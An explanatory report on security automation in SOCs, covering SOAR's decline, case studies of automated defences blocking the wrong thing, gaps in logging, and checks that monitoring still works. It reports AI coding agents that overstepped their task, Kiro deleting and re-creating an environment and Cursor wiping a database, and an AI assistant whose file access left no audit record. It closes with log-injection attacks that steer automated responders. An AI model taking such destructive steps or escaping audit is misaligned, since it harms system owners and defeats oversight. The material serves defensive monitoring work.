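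Gartner called SOAR obsolete in its 2024 Hype Cycles, annual charts that track technologies from early excitement to productive use, which Gartner calls the plateau. According to D3 Security's *Is SOAR Obsolete?*, Gartner cut SOAR's expected benefit from high to moderate in the chart for security operations and marked it "obsolete before plateau", although the supporting text had hardly changed from the year before. Wu (2024), in *Gartner Says SOAR Is Out*, reports the same "obsolete" label in the chart for IT service management. Torq's *Gartner Says “SOAR Is Obsolete” in ITSM Hype Cycle* quotes Gartner's complaint that SOAR needs continual development work, like other software, and that customers struggle to justify the expense.

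All three companies sell security automation, and Torq and Dropzone AI, Wu's employer, were promoting their own products as replacements for SOAR. Their accounts of Gartner's "obsolete" label agree, but the label described the prospects of a product category. SOCs kept running playbooks, as Lemon's steady figures for SOAR use show.

SOAR has changed mostly in who sells it and what they call it. At least 20 vendors once offered standalone SOAR products, according to TechTarget's *Is SOAR dead or alive?*. Larger security companies bought many of these vendors and built SOAR functions into their own platforms, while other vendors now describe their products as workflow automation or AI. Palo Alto Networks has named AgentiX as the successor to its SOAR product.

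TechTarget's interviews also help explain why customers were disappointed. Kevin Schmidt of Gartner said the code connecting a SOAR platform to other tools is sometimes "very brittle", and harder to maintain once the people who understood it have left. Consultants at Phoenix Cyber said some clients did not understand their own processes well enough to automate them.

AI agents may make playbooks easier to build, but security teams still have to decide what should happen after an alert. Thomas Kinsella, a co-founder of the automation company Tines, told TechTarget that a SOC that already knows the right playbook for an alert has no reason to use an agent. He would keep agents for uncertain work, such as judging an alert whose severity is unclear.

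There is still little evidence that AI agents will do better than SOAR. In an October 2025 research note, republished by Sangfor, Gartner's Eric Ahlm and Jeremy D'Hoinne called the claimed benefits of AI agents for SOCs "mostly unproven". They noted that some agents could already carry out response actions on other systems, and that nobody yet knew how much supervision those agents would need. By 2026 Gartner had placed such agents at its "Peak of Inflated Expectations", according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*. SOAR had fallen from the same peak to the bottom of the Hype Cycle curve by 2024.

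### Many credentials in one place

Lawson and Shoard describe SOAR as a control plane for a security team's tools, meaning one place from which to operate them all. To isolate a laptop, the platform must authenticate to the endpoint software, usually with a password or an API token. It needs separate credentials for the sign-in service, the firewall and the ticketing system. The SANS Institute found that 59% of organisations used more than ten security tools in their SOC. A platform connected to ten tools may hold ten credentials, and any it uses for containment must grant write access as well as read access.

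This makes the platform a much more valuable target than any one analyst's account. An intruder who takes control of it can use its connections without stealing each password. Requests to isolate a machine or lock an account would come from the platform's usual account, so other tools' audit logs would record them as the responder's actions. With access to the ticketing system, the intruder could also change the SOC's record of what happened. Separation of duties means dividing permissions so that no person or program can both act and control the record of the act. It fails if one platform holds both kinds of permission.

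SOAR platforms have had serious vulnerabilities. In June 2021 Palo Alto Networks disclosed a critical flaw in some versions of its SOAR product, Cortex XSOAR. The flaw let anyone who could reach an affected server over the network carry out unauthorised actions through its programming interface without logging in. The company released a fix and said it knew of no attacks using the flaw. The damage an attacker could do depended heavily on what the customer had connected to the server and with which permissions.

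Building SOAR into a SIEM can reduce the number of credentials that pass between products, but it puts response tools in the same product as the logs and detection rules. If one administrator account controls all of these, an intruder who steals it can act and then tamper with the evidence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns more generally that buying many products from a single vendor can create a single point of failure.

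An AI agent that works through a SOAR platform can also inherit the platform's connections, as Splunk's agent does. If an engineer gave a playbook broad access to the firewall in 2022, knowing that it would only block one address at a time, an agent added to the platform in 2026 may have the same access.

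## What happened when automated defences blocked the wrong thing?

Outside simulated networks like the one in the Navy's trial, automated defences have disabled hospital computers and cut a country off from Google Drive. The companies and regulators involved have described several of these failures in detail, sometimes minute by minute. None of the failures began with a SOC's own playbook, and companies have little reason to publish a report when they lock out their own staff for an hour. But the published cases involve permissions much like those that automated responders hold.

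The lessons for a SOC depend on what caused each failure. Some of these failures began with a faulty update to security software. In others, the software worked as designed but carried out a person's mistaken instruction.

### Faulty updates to security software

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a new file of virus definitions, the patterns its software uses to recognise malicious programs. One pattern also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run. The software had permission to quarantine or delete any file that matched, even part of the operating system. Computers running one version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

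Many companies distributed McAfee's updates from a central console. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reports that the console seemed to have spread the faulty file faster, and that it could not undo the damage because the affected computers were off the network. Someone usually had to visit each one, although one administrator got some of the restarting machines to fetch the repair from a server during startup.

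McAfee released the file at 6 a.m. Pacific time. Just under five hours later, Krebs on Security (2010) published a statement from the company, which had by then removed the file from its download servers for corporate users. Customers had already started a thread about the problem on McAfee's support forum at 9:54 a.m. That was less than an hour after the release if the forum used Eastern time, or almost four hours after if it used Pacific time.

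McAfee estimated that the file had affected less than 0.5% of its customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions outside guesses of up to 300,000 computers and an estimate that each would take 30 minutes to repair by hand. At that rate, the repairs would have taken up to 150,000 hours.

McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment (AFP, *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls*, 2010). According to *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a support technician's account of a meeting with a McAfee engineer, someone had altered the test environment to match a government customer's systems and nobody had changed it back, so the tests missed the false positive. Jason also writes that McAfee had no quick way to withdraw a bad file because it had already copied the file to many servers.

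A faulty update to Microsoft Defender on 13 January 2023 did less damage, but Microsoft could not fully undo it. One of Defender's optional rules blocks certain risky actions by macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. After the update, the rule also matched ordinary Windows shortcuts, and Defender deleted them from people's Start menus and taskbars. Only customers who had set the rule to block actions rather than just record them lost shortcuts.

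The problem started at 08:51 UTC, according to a Microsoft notice that administrators shared on Microsoft Tech Community. Woodgate (2023) explains in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that Microsoft's corrected update stopped the deletions but did not restore any shortcuts. Microsoft supplied a script that could recreate them for many of the affected applications, and was still improving it ten days later. Woodgate does not say how many computers were affected.

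Customers with the fuller versions of Defender could search its records for the rule's actions. But *Latest Defender Update KB2267602 Bug Deletes Shortcuts* quotes an administrator who found that some deletions never appeared in the search console and that the deleted files were not in quarantine. If this single report is right, that team had an incomplete record of what its security software had done.

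CrowdStrike's July 2024 update caused far more disruption, although the company's software did not mistake any file for malware. Its endpoint software, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for, called Rapid Response Content.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that had 21 fields, when the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read the missing 21st value, which crashed Windows. The program that checked new patterns was also written for 21 values, so it approved the new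 pattern. All 12 of the company's automated test cases had accepted anything in that field.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). That averages about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available.

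CrowdStrike had released the file to gather more data about new attack techniques. Withdrawing it protected computers that came online later but did not fix those that had already crashed. It took ten days for about 99% of Windows sensors to be online again, close to the normal level. The outage also left a gap in monitoring, because an offline sensor sends no records to the SOC.

CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but these precautions did not cover Rapid Response Content. The company added staged releases and customer controls for it afterwards.

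### A block request that nobody checked

Italy's Piracy Shield is a platform for blocking illegal streams of live sport. Companies that own the broadcasting rights submit internet addresses and domain names, and Italian internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. The platform enforces copyright, but it works much like a containment playbook because reports trigger blocks without further review.

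At 18:56 on 19 October 2024, the sports broadcaster DAZN submitted a blocking request that included an address and a domain belonging to Google, according to *Delibera n. 400/24/CONS* (2024), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM. The domain supports Google Drive and YouTube. TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder* describes an almost total loss of service from around 21:00. At 00:17 and 00:20, more than five hours after its original request, DAZN asked providers to lift the blocks. Twelve hours into the incident, 13.5% of users still could not reach the Google address, according to industry group figures in TorrentFreak's *Tech Industry Urges EU to Halt Italy's Overreaching Anti-Piracy Measures*.

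A company that requests a block has to upload evidence that the address is streaming a match illegally. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025), a study of Piracy Shield's effects, explains that the platform stores the evidence but nobody assesses it before the block takes effect. AGCOM examined DAZN's evidence only after the outage, found it inadequate and formally warned the company on 23 October.

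Massimiliano Capitanio, an AGCOM commissioner, argued that Google could have prevented the outage by registering with the platform, so that AGCOM could put Google Drive on its "do not block" list. TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk* reports that he also pointed out that providers had blocked about 600 other domains and 200 addresses that day without problems. Even if all of those blocks were correct, a success rate above 99% did not prevent a national outage. The harm from an error depended on what the platform blocked, and nothing in the process distinguished a pirate stream from a service that millions of people use.

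### An abuse complaint that shut down a storage service

On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee was handling a complaint about a phishing site stored on R2, the company's storage service. The employee mistakenly disabled the R2 Gateway, which handles every customer's requests, instead of that one site. All requests to R2 failed for the next 59 minutes.

Cloudflare (2025) attributes the outage to human error and, above all, to missing controls. The tool for handling complaints could disable an entire product, and it did not identify the account as Cloudflare's own. An existing check stopped staff from blocking the company's own hostnames, but it did not cover disabling a product.

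Cloudflare's alerts went off three minutes after the outage began, and an engineer was working on the problem a minute later. Engineers needed another 24 minutes to find the cause. They then tried to turn the gateway back on with an internal administration tool, but the tool relied on R2. They had to call in a team with deeper access to the systems, and service returned 31 minutes after they identified the cause.

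The outage also caused some customers to lose logs. Cloudflare delivers logs of web traffic to its customers, many of whom have them sent to R2. Logs that could not reach R2 filled the delivery system's queues, and it began dropping entries. Delivery jobs that used R2 lost up to 13.6% of their data, and jobs that sent logs elsewhere lost up to 4.5%. Even a company that did not use R2 could therefore have a gap in its SIEM because someone at Cloudflare had mishandled an unrelated complaint.

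After the outage, Cloudflare took the option to disable products off its complaint-handling screen while it built better safeguards. It also began work on requiring a second person to approve such actions.

### AI agents with an engineer's permissions

The best-documented outage linked to an AI agent involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

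Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, also includes Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineer had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

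Both accounts therefore involve excessive permissions, but they differ on whether it matters that an AI tool was using them. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage. But an engineer fixing a small problem will usually hesitate before deleting the environment, and that hesitation may be why excessive permissions can go years without causing trouble. If the Financial Times report is accurate, Kiro took a step that its user probably would not have taken.

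Agents can also act too quickly for anyone to intervene. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The article wrongly identifies Anthropic as Cursor's operator, so it is weaker evidence than the accounts of the Kiro outage.

Neither Kiro nor Cursor was working as a security responder. These cases show the damage an agent can do with an engineer's permissions, but not how often a responder would make a similar mistake.

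In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the software reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein expects more such outages as companies put agents in charge of keeping systems running. He compares this to automating a control system, with software more complex than any people have built before. He was responding to a proposal by Boris Tane, who runs a company in the field, that agents respond first to every alert and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Under that arrangement, an agent that misjudged a problem as solved would not call anyone.

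AI can also contribute to outages without an agent touching the affected system. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) traced some of the outages in a run in November 2026 to patches for security flaws that AI had discovered. IT teams were hurrying to install the patches, some of which caused failures.

### What the failures have in common

| Case | Type of failure | Scale | Time until discovery or correction | Recovery | Effect on records |
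|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Faulty update, then automatic decisions | Under 0.5% of customers | File withdrawn for corporate users within five hours | Mostly by hand, about 30 minutes per computer | Affected computers lost contact with the central console |
| Defender, 2023 | Faulty update, then automatic decisions | No published total | Recovery advice by the next day | Partial, with scripts still changing after ten days | Some deletions reportedly missing from the search console |
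| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | 8.5 million devices | File withdrawn after 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online after ten days | No records from crashed computers |
| Google Drive in Italy, 2024 | Human request, carried out automatically | Users across Italy | Reversal requested after more than five hours | Some users still blocked after 12 hours | None reported |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Human action through a powerful tool | All R2 customers | First alerts three minutes after impact | 59 minutes | Up to 13.6% of data lost from some log deliveries |
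| Kiro, 2025 | AI agent with an engineer's permissions; cause disputed | One service in one region | Not published | About 13 hours | None reported |

In most of these cases, one file or one action reached every customer or user of a service. Automated responders usually affect fewer people, because they act on one account or machine at a time. But they can affect a whole company if the machine runs its sign-in service, or if a faulty detection rule matches every laptop at once.

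A staged release would have limited the damage from the faulty updates. One reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center avoided the McAfee problem by testing every new definitions file on a small pilot group, but this leaves the remaining computers without the latest protection while they wait. One of the McAfee engineer's recommendations was to delay updates and let others find the faults, but Jason asks what would happen if everybody did the same. CrowdStrike's new system addresses this by choosing a small group to receive each file first. The company then checks for crashes and surges of false positives before releasing the file more widely.

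Staging is less useful against a single wrong action. Cloudflare's employee disabled one service, and that action had no smaller version to try first. A check on the target would have been more helpful, and two of the cases already had a partial one. Piracy Shield had a list of services that providers must not block, but Google Drive was not on it. Cloudflare's check covered hostnames but not products. McAfee responded to its own failure by planning better protection for critical system files.

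A SOC's list of machines that its responder must never isolate is likely to have similar gaps. Sommese and colleagues point out that even the operators of critical services may not know everything those services depend on. The payroll clerk's company would probably remember to list its directory servers but could easily forget the small server that forwards their logs.

Recovery was slow in two cases because the repair tools depended on what had failed. McAfee's console needed the network connections that the update had broken, and Cloudflare's administration tool needed R2. A SOC can create the same problem, for example if a playbook locks the accounts of the analysts who can use Defender's central list of reversible actions.

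### Do users' complaints expose wrong blocks quickly?

People complain when something stops working, and the largest wrong blocks generally came to light quickly. McAfee's forum filled with complaints within hours. Giorgio Bonfiglio, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, publicly traced the Google Drive outage to Piracy Shield the same evening. At Cloudflare, however, the company's own alerts came six minutes before staff passed on reports from customers.

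These cases are well known partly because so many people noticed them, so they provide little evidence about smaller mistakes, which Sommese and colleagues looked for directly. AGCOM does not publish Piracy Shield's full blocklist, so the researchers used a leaked copy containing 10,918 internet addresses and about 42,700 domain names, and checked its entries against two official and commercial lookup sites. They then searched for other websites that relied on the same addresses and opened the ones that still responded to see what they were.

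In June 2025, researchers found 510 websites unrelated to streaming that were fully or partly blocked in Italy. The sites included hotels, restaurants and company pages, and 19 Albanian websites shared a single blocked address. Almost all were affected because blocking an internet address blocks every site that uses it. Affected domains had been blocked for about 320 days on average.

That average has two weaknesses. It appears to include many domains whose purpose the researchers could not determine. It also excludes blocks that providers had already lifted, because the researchers had no dates for them. Excluding them would make wrong blocks seem to last longer than they do, but providers had lifted only 1.4% of the address blocks on the list, so this omission probably has little effect.

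A complaint can fail to expose a block. A Portuguese hosting company had rented an IP address that Piracy Shield had blocked months earlier. In May 2024, it noticed that email to and from its Italian customers had stopped. It asked its supplier for a different address, which solved its problem after 16 days of disruption. The company did not know that Piracy Shield was the cause, and the block stayed in place. At the time, no official site let companies check whether an address was blocked.

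The Kiro outage also suggests that users can't be relied on to raise the alarm. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries, although the service for checking cloud spending was reportedly down for about 13 hours. This may be because few people need to check their spending at a particular moment.

Users therefore give good warning of a mistaken block when many of them need the blocked service immediately and can reach someone who knows about the block. A payroll clerk with a locked account would call the help desk within minutes. If the same playbook cut off the server that forwards the company's logs, everyone could keep working and would have no reason to call.

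## How would anyone notice that monitoring had been weakened?

A large cloud company lost its customers' logs twice in the autumn of 2024, while the services those customers used kept running. In 2025, an outside researcher found that one of Microsoft's AI assistants could open a file without the access appearing in the audit log. Automated responders did not cause these failures, but a responder that cut off a log feed or hid part of a record would leave a similar gap in the logs.

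### Two companies that lost their customers' logs

At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that collect logs inside Microsoft's cloud began to fail. Microsoft had changed its logging service to remove a limit, and the change contained a bug. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes the company's preliminary review. The programs kept collecting entries and saving them on their own machines, but the part that uploaded them gradually froze. Restarting a program fixed the fault and uploaded the entries it still had. If its local storage had filled up, new entries had overwritten the oldest ones, which Microsoft could not recover.

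Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September and had a workaround in place by 19 September, according to Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024). Some services still had incomplete logs until 3 October. The fault continued to spread after Microsoft detected it, and the company's virtual desktop service began losing entries on 14 September. The workaround was to restart the programs or their servers, which may have delayed other logs, as Ferreira notes in *Multiple Services*.

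The affected products included Sentinel and Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service. If the payroll clerk's company had used both that month, some of the attacker's failed sign-ins might never have reached the SIEM, and the password-spraying rule might not have matched the rest.

Customers had little to alert them to the fault. In a notice quoted by Business Insider, Microsoft said it "only affected the collection of log events" and did not affect any service's uptime. Microsoft said it had told every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and received no notice, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Both could be true, since Microsoft posted its notices in administration tools that the right person may not have checked.

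Cloudflare's failure on 14 November 2024 was much shorter. Cloudflare (2024) traces it to a change that added one more type of log to its delivery service. A bug produced a blank configuration, which the forwarding program treated as an instruction not to send logs to any customer. Engineers noticed and reversed the change in under five minutes.

By then an old safeguard had made things worse by sending every customer's logs when the configuration was missing. Cloudflare had added it to avoid losing logs, at a time when it had far less traffic. The extra logs created about 40 times the usual number of buffers, the temporary stores that hold logs before delivery, and the buffering system stopped responding. Nobody had configured that system's own protection against such a surge.

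Over roughly three and a half hours, Cloudflare lost about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent, or around 360 billion entries at its usual rate of 4.5 trillion a day. The company admitted that it had not regularly tested whether its systems could cope when the first safeguard took over, and planned to start doing so.

Cloudflare's staff knew about the bad configuration within minutes, but its public status notices, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2024), described "delays" in processing logs. A customer who read them would probably have waited for the missing entries to arrive. Cloudflare published its full explanation 12 days later, though it may have contacted affected customers before then.

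### Files that Copilot opened without a record

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's files for an employee. Microsoft says in its documentation that it automatically logs Copilot activity for customers with auditing turned on. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that Copilot had opened it.

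In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman explains that he found the flaw by chance while testing a product feature that relied on the audit entries, some of which were missing. A dishonest employee could have used the gap to read confidential files without leaving a record, but Korman found that access could also go unrecorded by accident.

He reported the problem immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft gave 17 August as the date for a full fix. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test after the fix in which the audit records did list the files that Copilot had used.

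Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether customers should be told. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and told him it would not issue a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). It also had no plans to notify customers, who did not need to install anything. Korman argued that customers' existing logs could still be wrong, and that companies with a legal duty to track access to health records needed to know.

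Microsoft's policy makes sense for flaws that a fix fully resolves, but less so for gaps in an audit log, because investigators and courts may rely on the old entries years later. The gap may also have affected a long period of logs. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, almost a year before Korman found it.

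### Why silence is misleading

An analyst who sees no alerts cannot tell from the screen whether there are no attacks or the monitoring has failed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's May 2025 guidance warns that a failed query often returns no report, and that staff can mistake this for having nothing to report. In its example, a SIEM misses an attack because it compares current activity with a baseline of normal activity set before the company changed. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested also took empty search results to mean there was nothing to report.

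Partial failures are particularly easy to miss because other alerts keep arriving. WatchGuard runs a service that monitors customers' systems for attacks. A task that fed it Microsoft 365 data stopped working properly on Saturday 24 January 2026, according to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026). The service lost some detections for more than 56 hours, while Microsoft's own alerts continued.

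Endpoint software can also protect a computer without reporting on it. Trend Micro described a faulty August update that could stop its monitoring component from starting. Real-time protection still worked on affected computers, so users had no reason to complain, but the SOC received no records from that component. Trend Micro could not supply the missing records afterwards.

Records can also disappear after collection. Pingoru's *CoreWeave* (2026) reproduces a notice from 24 November 2026, in which the cloud company CoreWeave said it was failing to keep some audit records in two regions. The missing records included changes to permissions. An investigator who searched the remaining records for an unauthorised change could find nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody had made one.

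CISA's August 2026 reference design for logging includes a self-assessment, and one of its questions is whether the organisation can detect that its logging has degraded (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*).

### Checking that logs still arrive

The simplest check is a regular test message. A small program on each log source writes a marked entry at a set interval, such as every 15 minutes, and the SIEM raises an alert if an entry doesn't arrive. If a company can't install a program on a source, such as Microsoft's sign-in service, a test account can sign in on a schedule instead. If a playbook isolated the server that forwards the payroll company's logs, the SOC would know within about half an hour.

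A single test message may get through during a partial failure. If Cloudflare lost entries at random, one message had a 45% chance of arriving, but 14 messages spread over the three and a half hours had almost no chance of all arriving. The SOC also has to choose how long to wait for each message, because a short limit will produce false alarms when logs are late, as some of Microsoft's were during its workaround.

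Test messages only cover sources that someone has listed. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) sets out new American rules for federal agencies, which show how many sources can be left out. To reach Level 3 of the rules' scale, as agencies must by mid-2027, an agency has to list at least 90% of the devices and software in a system and have searchable logs from at least 90% of those listed. An agency could meet both requirements with no searchable logs from 19% of the system's devices and software.

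A volume baseline covers all the entries from a source instead of a few test messages. The SIEM counts the entries each hour, compares the count with the same hour in previous weeks, and raises an alert if it is unusually low. This works best for large failures. In September 2024, a faulty change at Sentry, which collects error reports from software, lasted 48 minutes. Sentry's *Event ingestion Issue* (2024) gives the losses as 62.4% of events in Asia, 34.4% in Europe and 4.3% in the United States. An alert set to go off after a 20% drop would have caught the losses in Asia and Europe but missed those in the United States. A 4% threshold would have caught all of them, but ordinary variation would often trigger it too.

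A baseline that updates itself may also miss gradual losses, because it can accept each small drop as normal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that if an attacker is already inside the network when a team builds its baseline, the SIEM may treat the attacker's activity as normal. The Centre expects a baseline to take at least several weeks to build and advises teams to check during that time that seemingly normal activity really is normal.

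Neither check would have found the Copilot gap. Office 365 for IT Pros describes it as an audit event without the file's name, so the entry could arrive on time and count towards the total. Both checks would also miss an exclusion in a detection rule, because it doesn't change how many log entries arrive. An exclusion reduces the number of alerts, but that is usually its purpose.

### Planting events that must raise an alert

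To test the whole monitoring path, someone has to do something harmless that should raise an alert. At the payroll company, a tester could make a series of failed sign-ins to test accounts, then a successful one. The tester would then check that the SIEM has the entries, that the rule matched them and that an alert reached the right person in time. Someone other than the responder should choose the tests and check the results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends regular exercises with well-known attack techniques and occasional tests of new ones.

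Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows why these tests need repeating. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers built an agent, changed several settings and waited 24 hours for the audit entries described in Microsoft's documentation. Four kinds of action left no entry, including changes to the agent's own logging.

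Microsoft fixed the problem, and in October Datadog found all four kinds of entry in the log. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two kinds were missing again, including the one for changes to logging. Both were still unreliable in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault. A company that tested only in October would have believed the problem was over.

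A planted event tests only one rule under one set of conditions. A SOC with 300 rules that runs ten tests a day would take a month to test each rule once. Even then, if an exclusion applies only to one accounting program, a test that uses a different program will still raise an alert and won't reveal the exclusion.

AI agents are harder to test this way because the planted event really is harmless. If the agent closes the alert, it may have missed the signs of an attack, or it may have correctly worked out that the sign-ins came from a test account. The event therefore has to look like an attack in all the evidence the agent can see. A SOC that gives the agent a list of test accounts to prevent confusion learns only how the agent treats accounts on that list.

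### Comparing records and watching for changes

If two programs separately record the same action, the SOC can compare their records. For example, when a responder isolates a laptop, the responder's audit log should contain the request, and the endpoint software should record the isolation. A scheduled search can match the two entries by laptop and time and send any unmatched entry to a person. An isolation with no matching request could mean that the responder's log is incomplete or that someone else isolated the laptop.

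Copilot also leaves more than one record. Office 365 for IT Pros lists the audit log, a compliance record in the user's mailbox and an interaction history that administrators can request. Datadog suggests using sign-in records to identify who was using Copilot Studio while its audit entries were missing. The sign-in records would give investigators a list of people to ask, but would not show which settings those people changed.

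Two records are only useful for this check if they come from different sources. During its 2024 failure, Microsoft lost some logs from its service for digitally signing software, and so charged customers too little. A customer who compared the log with the bill might have found that they agreed, because the missing entries had reduced both. Also, some mismatches will be harmless, for instance if two systems' clocks differ by a few minutes.

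The same problem arises when an AI agent writes the summary that people use to check its work. CISA's reference design treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. According to Zorz, CISA advises agencies to keep the output linked to the original record so that someone can challenge the result. A reviewer checking a closed alert needs to read the original log entries as well as the agent's explanation.

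Another check is to raise an alert for every change to a detection rule, suppression or log setting. The alert should go to someone other than the responder, by a route the responder cannot change, and that person should compare the change with a list of approved changes. The alert should include the full text before and after the edit, since a short summary could easily miss a change like SigmaHQ's 2021 addition of one file path to an existing list.

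This check works only if the product records the change, which Copilot Studio did not reliably do. It also misses damage that does not change any settings, such as locking the account that a log feed uses. Customers get no such alert when a cloud company changes its own systems, which is how Microsoft and Cloudflare lost their logs. Tamper-evident logs have a similar limit, because they can reveal later changes to an entry but not an event that was never recorded.

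The American standards agency NIST covers logging failures in control AU-5 of its security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The control requires an organisation to decide who should receive an alert when audit logging fails, how quickly, and what else should happen. Optional additions include a warning when log storage is nearly full, real-time alerts for chosen failures, and shutting down all or part of a system that can no longer keep an audit log.

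AU-5 leaves most of the important choices to the organisation. A SOC could send the alert to a queue that its AI agent manages, which would let the agent close a warning about its own log. The system also has to detect the failure before it can send an alert. Microsoft's programs were still collecting entries, and Copilot was still producing audit events, so a check on whether logging was running might have found nothing wrong.

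If a responder stops acting whenever its audit log stops, it can't take actions that nobody can check, but a broken log feed also leaves the company without automated containment. A compromise would be to let the responder keep investigating but require a person to approve each action until the log is working again.

### How many hidden alerts must someone read?

None of these checks directly measures how many real attacks an exclusion hides. For that, someone has to read a random sample of the hidden alerts. In the earlier example, an exclusion hid 904 of 1,000 daily alerts, including four triggered by real attacks.

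If an analyst reads *n* of the 904 alerts, the chance that the sample misses all four real ones is:

(904 − *n*)/904 × (903 − *n*)/903 × (902 − *n*)/902 × (901 − *n*)/901

For *n* = 476, the chance of missing every real attack is 428/904 × 427/903 × 426/902 × 425/901, or just under 5%. An analyst therefore has to read 476 alerts, more than half of the hidden alerts, for a 95% chance of finding at least one real attack that day. At ten minutes each, they would take about 79 hours, so the SOC would lose much of the time the exclusion had saved.

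The SOC can check far fewer alerts each day if it can wait longer to catch a real one. If it checks 65 a day, the chance of missing all four real alerts on any one day is about 74%. With four new real alerts each day, the chance of missing all of them for ten days is 0.74^10, or about 5%.

| Alerts read per day | Chance of finding a real attack on day 1 | By day 3 | By day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 24% | 59% |
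| 65 | 26% | 59% | 95% |
| 150 | 52% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 476 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Reading 65 alerts a day still takes nearly 11 hours, more than one analyst's shift, and the SOC must accept a delay of up to ten days for the same 95% chance. During that time the exclusion would hide 40 real alerts, and the sample would include about three of them on average. By then, an attacker could have moved well beyond the first computer. The SOC can learn from the sample that the exclusion is harmful, but analysts then have to search the stored logs for the other attacks.

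The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every real attack they read. If they recognise only 80%, the ten-day chance falls from 95% to about 91%. The chance falls further if attacks are rarer. If the exclusion hid one real alert a day instead of four, analysts who read 65 a day and recognised every attack would have only a 53% chance of finding one in ten days. Finding nothing in that time is therefore fairly good evidence that the exclusion isn't hiding four attacks a day, but poor evidence that it isn't hiding one.

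A SOC can use its time better by sampling more of the alerts suppressed by new exclusions and by exclusions that affect important accounts. Whoever draws the sample must be independent of the responder, which could otherwise leave out alerts it had misjudged.

The SOC can sample hidden alerts only if they are recorded somewhere. An alert that an agent has closed normally stays in the SIEM, where an analyst can reopen it. But an exclusion written into a detection rule prevents the alert from being created. To sample what the exclusion hides, the SOC has to keep running the old version of the rule in the background and save its matches without sending them to the queue.

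## Can an attacker turn the responder against the defenders?

A software bug or a careless exclusion can weaken monitoring by accident, but an attacker can also weaken it deliberately, because attackers write part of what a responder reads. The log of a sign-in attempt includes the username that the person typed, and a web server records the address each visitor requested and the name their browser gave. The attacker in the payroll clerk's case had therefore supplied some of the evidence before any responder looked at it.

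An attacker can put text into a log without access to the logging system. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that applications often copy the input that caused an error into the error message, so any user who can trigger an error can do this. A company can't simply stop recording such text, because it is often the best evidence of an attack.

### Blocking innocent addresses in 2007

The problem is older than AI agents. In June 2007, a developer of log analysis software announced that outsiders could manipulate DenyHosts, BlockHosts and Fail2ban, three popular programs that served as simple automated responders (Cid, 2007). Each program watched a server's logs for repeated failed logins and blocked the address they came from.

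Cid's article *Log injection* shows that an outsider could send text that made the programs misread who had tried to connect. They would then block an innocent address that the outsider had chosen. An outsider could even make DenyHosts block every address, so that the server refused remote logins from everyone, including its administrators. A list of protected addresses did not help, according to Cid's announcement, quoted in Ormandy's (2007) reply on the Full Disclosure mailing list.

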